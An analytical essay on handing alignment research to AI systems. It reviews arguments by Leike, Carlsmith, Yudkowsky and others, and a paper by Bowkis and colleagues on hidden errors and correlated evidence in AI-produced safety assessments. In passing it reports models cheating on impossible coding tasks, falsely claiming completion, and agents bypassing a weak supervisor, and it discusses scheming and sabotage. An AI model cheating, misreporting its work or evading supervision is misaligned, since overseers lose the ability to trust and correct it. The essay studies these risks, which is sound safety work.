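In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours making training data to help align a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. With about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. The scores came from Petri audits, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise those same scores, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158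 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The result is encouraging for small steps between models but is little evidence about large ones.

### Is a trusted human-level researcher enough?

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people can leave aligning superintelligence to a model once they have one that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They could still understand the model's work, because alignment research is their own field. If people could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, such a model could too, and presumably faster.

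He thinks alignment research could still be automated despite his team's lack of progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. PGR, automated audits and simulated attacks already make some areas of alignment measurable. Where models lack a sense of which ideas are promising, people could let them try many, filter the results, and have the models repeat the most interesting experiments.

Repeating an experiment can show that the first result was luck, but if the experiment measures the wrong thing, every repetition will give the same misleading answer. One commenter on Leike's post makes a similar objection to his first example, saying that researchers can compute PGR but that it doesn't capture the hard part of the problem.

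Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, also sees AI research that matches or exceeds the work of top human experts as the milestone. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that reaching it would let people do at least as well as they could have done with human labour, but much faster. That speed could be essential if AI capabilities advance quickly. To get there safely, people would have to evaluate the research well enough and prevent or contain sabotage by the AI. He expects evaluation to be easier for experimental work than for conceptual work, which has nothing as clear as an experimental result to settle disagreements. He thinks research done by AI could provide evidence of danger even where full automation isn't safe.

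Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, gives two conditions for delegation in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). The AI agents must be at least as capable as the people they replace, and developers must have good grounds to trust them. The second condition must hold until the agents finish the work. Passing an alignment test on the first day would not be enough, because the agents may change as they learn and build successors.

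John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, worries more about bad research than about sabotage. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that early AIs used for alignment research are likely to produce solutions that look good to their developers but don't work on much more capable systems. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* makes the related point that early successes may leave little margin for error if the approach later fails.

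Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, objects that human judgement isn't a reliable target. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he points out that people who rate AI outputs make predictable errors, so a system that learns their judgements perfectly will learn those errors too. He and Nate Soares also argue, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust with the job.

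The main disagreement is over whether there will be a period when AI systems are capable enough to solve alignment but people can still check their work. Leike expects one, while Yudkowsky and Soares don't. Anthropic's two studies can't settle this, because in both, people had already defined the problem as improving a score.

### Errors without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine what could go wrong even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. They imagine a series of models, each helping to align the next. For every new model, the agents and their human colleagues produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

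Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment research done by AI could contain mistakes nobody notices, so people release a dangerous model because they believe it is safe. They set aside two other ways the process could fail. The current model could sabotage the research, or the research could fail to find a way to align the next model, in which case people would at least know not to release it.

The argument starts from the fact that researchers can't directly measure what they care about. To find out whether a powerful model would misbehave when it could do serious harm, they would have to put it in that position. So they use proxies instead, such as honesty tests, signs of deception in a model's activations, or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to decide what a good result on the proxy implies about the new model. This is a fuzzy task, and people's judgement on it may be systematically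 wrong.

Suppose a model never lies in an honesty test. It may be honest, it may recognise the test, or the test may cover only situations in which lying has no benefit. The score is correct in all three cases, but only the first supports releasing the model.

Delegation changes who makes these judgements. Early on, people choose the measures and decide what the results mean, while agents write code and run tests. Even then, the agents make many small choices, such as how to build a test scenario and which results to emphasise. Later, agents might invent the measures and write the safety assessment. A flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that tried to improve results on it.

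Human researchers make mistakes too, of course. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why mistakes in AI research could be harder to find:

- **Optimisation:** Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't.
- **Unfamiliar errors:** An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is facing a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.
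- **Shared training:** Copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes.
- **Volume:** Agents can produce far more research than people have time to read carefully.
- **Difficult arguments:** A solution for very capable systems might depend on concepts that people can't follow.

Current models provide some evidence for this concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. People can catch these errors because they know the tasks are impossible, but they usually won't know whether an open research question can be answered.

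Science has often recovered from mistakes that whole fields shared. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not have the same chance to recover, because they could discover a shared mistake only when a released model causes serious harm.

### Adding up the evidence

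Even if every paper is right about its own experiment, an overall assessment can be badly wrong. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. She has ten papers, each with an 80% chance of a favourable result if the model isn't scheming and a 40% chance if it is. All ten results are favourable. If the results are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.

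Suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model gets favourable results just as often as one that isn't scheming. Taking this possibility into account, the chance of scheming is about 1 in 41, a hundred times higher than before. Another thousand papers that rely on the theory would hardly change this figure, but one good test of the theory could.

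The developer can correct for the shared theory if she knows about it. Bowkis and colleagues expect many connections to be harder to see. The same model may have written all the papers, and their reviewers may share a bias. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so becomes unreliable at once.

A commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' summary of the paper gives an example from the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts who priced packages of loans estimated how the risks were connected using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model worked well under those conditions, but together they greatly understated the danger.

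People could read only the ten papers that an agent picks as the most important from a collection of thousands, but they would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent carry out a few new studies designed to capture what the whole collection found. Another agent would try to predict the collection's conclusions from the new studies, and developers could score the new studies by how well it did. The score would measure how well the new studies represent the old ones, but if the old ones all relied on a false theory, new studies that represented them accurately would rely on it too.

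Existing oversight methods don't solve the problem either. Amplification and debate divide a question into parts, and work best when the answers combine in a simple way, as in a logical argument. A safety assessment, however, has to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, since one debater estimates how likely several claims are to be true together. But it would still accept any false theory that all its human judges believe.

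Bowkis and colleagues suggest that Bayesian belief networks could help. These are diagrams that show how uncertain claims depend on one another, and safety engineers already use similar methods. In the example above, such a network would connect the ten papers to the theory and give the correct answer of 1 in 41, but only because somebody had already identified the theory and put a number on the chance that it was wrong.

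### Would people simply trust AI research less?

Another commenter on the summary thinks people will notice mistakes in AI research and give it less weight. Millions of AI papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands by humans. In that case the main problem would be lost productivity, and overconfidence would be less of a danger.

This seems plausible for careful readers, and it would make disaster less likely. But it would remove much of the benefit of automation, because people would have more research without being much better informed. A general discount doesn't tell them which papers are wrong, and a company in a hurry to release a model may not apply one. Someone in the same discussion describes trying to build an interface that shows each study's hypothesis, shared assumptions and data, with a simple way to repeat the work, but so far they haven't found a version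 they prefer to their usual way of working.

An engineer who tests robots and other physical AI systems replies that part of the problem is easier to supervise than the paper suggests. Engineers can measure which situations they have tested and search for ones they have missed. The engineer accepts that this doesn't show whether a test is relevant to alignment, or how to combine connected evidence. It also works less well if a system behaves differently because someone is testing it.

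### Testing Leike's replies

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, made an early version of this argument in a comment on Leike's post, and Leike answered each of his points. Pfau argued that closely related models would share subtle errors, that every part of research involves fuzzy judgements, and that good judgement might become less common as models go beyond what people can supervise.

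On shared errors, he expects a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. When they see a recurring mistake, they can change the agents' instructions to avoid it. Something like this happened in Anthropic's April experiment, where people spotted agents bypassing the weak supervisor and disqualified their results. The reply is less convincing for mistakes that reviewers share with the agents, because nobody would know what to change. Reviewing each of the 1,601 methods in the August study for an hour would also take one person 40 working weeks, so she would need some other way to identify the important ones.

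Leike also thinks that most of the small judgements in research don't matter much. He is probably right, but this makes the ones that do matter harder to find. Suppose a project involves 500 judgements, and a mistake in any one of five of them would overturn its conclusion. A reviewer who checks 50 at random has a 59% chance of missing all five. In the August study, for example, the number of prompts in the instruction-following test looks like a minor detail, but it determined how large a loss of ability the study could miss.

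Leike replies to the worry about judgement beyond human level that developers only need a system that works at human level, so they can collect examples from alignment researchers. The automated researcher can then work out how to go further, he says. This would avoid training on questions that no person can judge. But a model that learns from researchers' judgements will also learn their mistakes, and researchers disagree on some of the most important questions. For instance, Leike's examples would teach a model to read the evidence about automation quite differently from Yudkowsky's.

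Developers could test these replies before delegating more. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, while a second team tries to find them with AI help. They also suggest giving agents the notes and code from finished projects and comparing how well agents and people continue the work. If the second team missed many of the planted errors, developers would have a strong reason not to let agents write safety assessments. If it found nearly all of them, developers would still need to know whether the planted errors resembled the ones agents make by accident.
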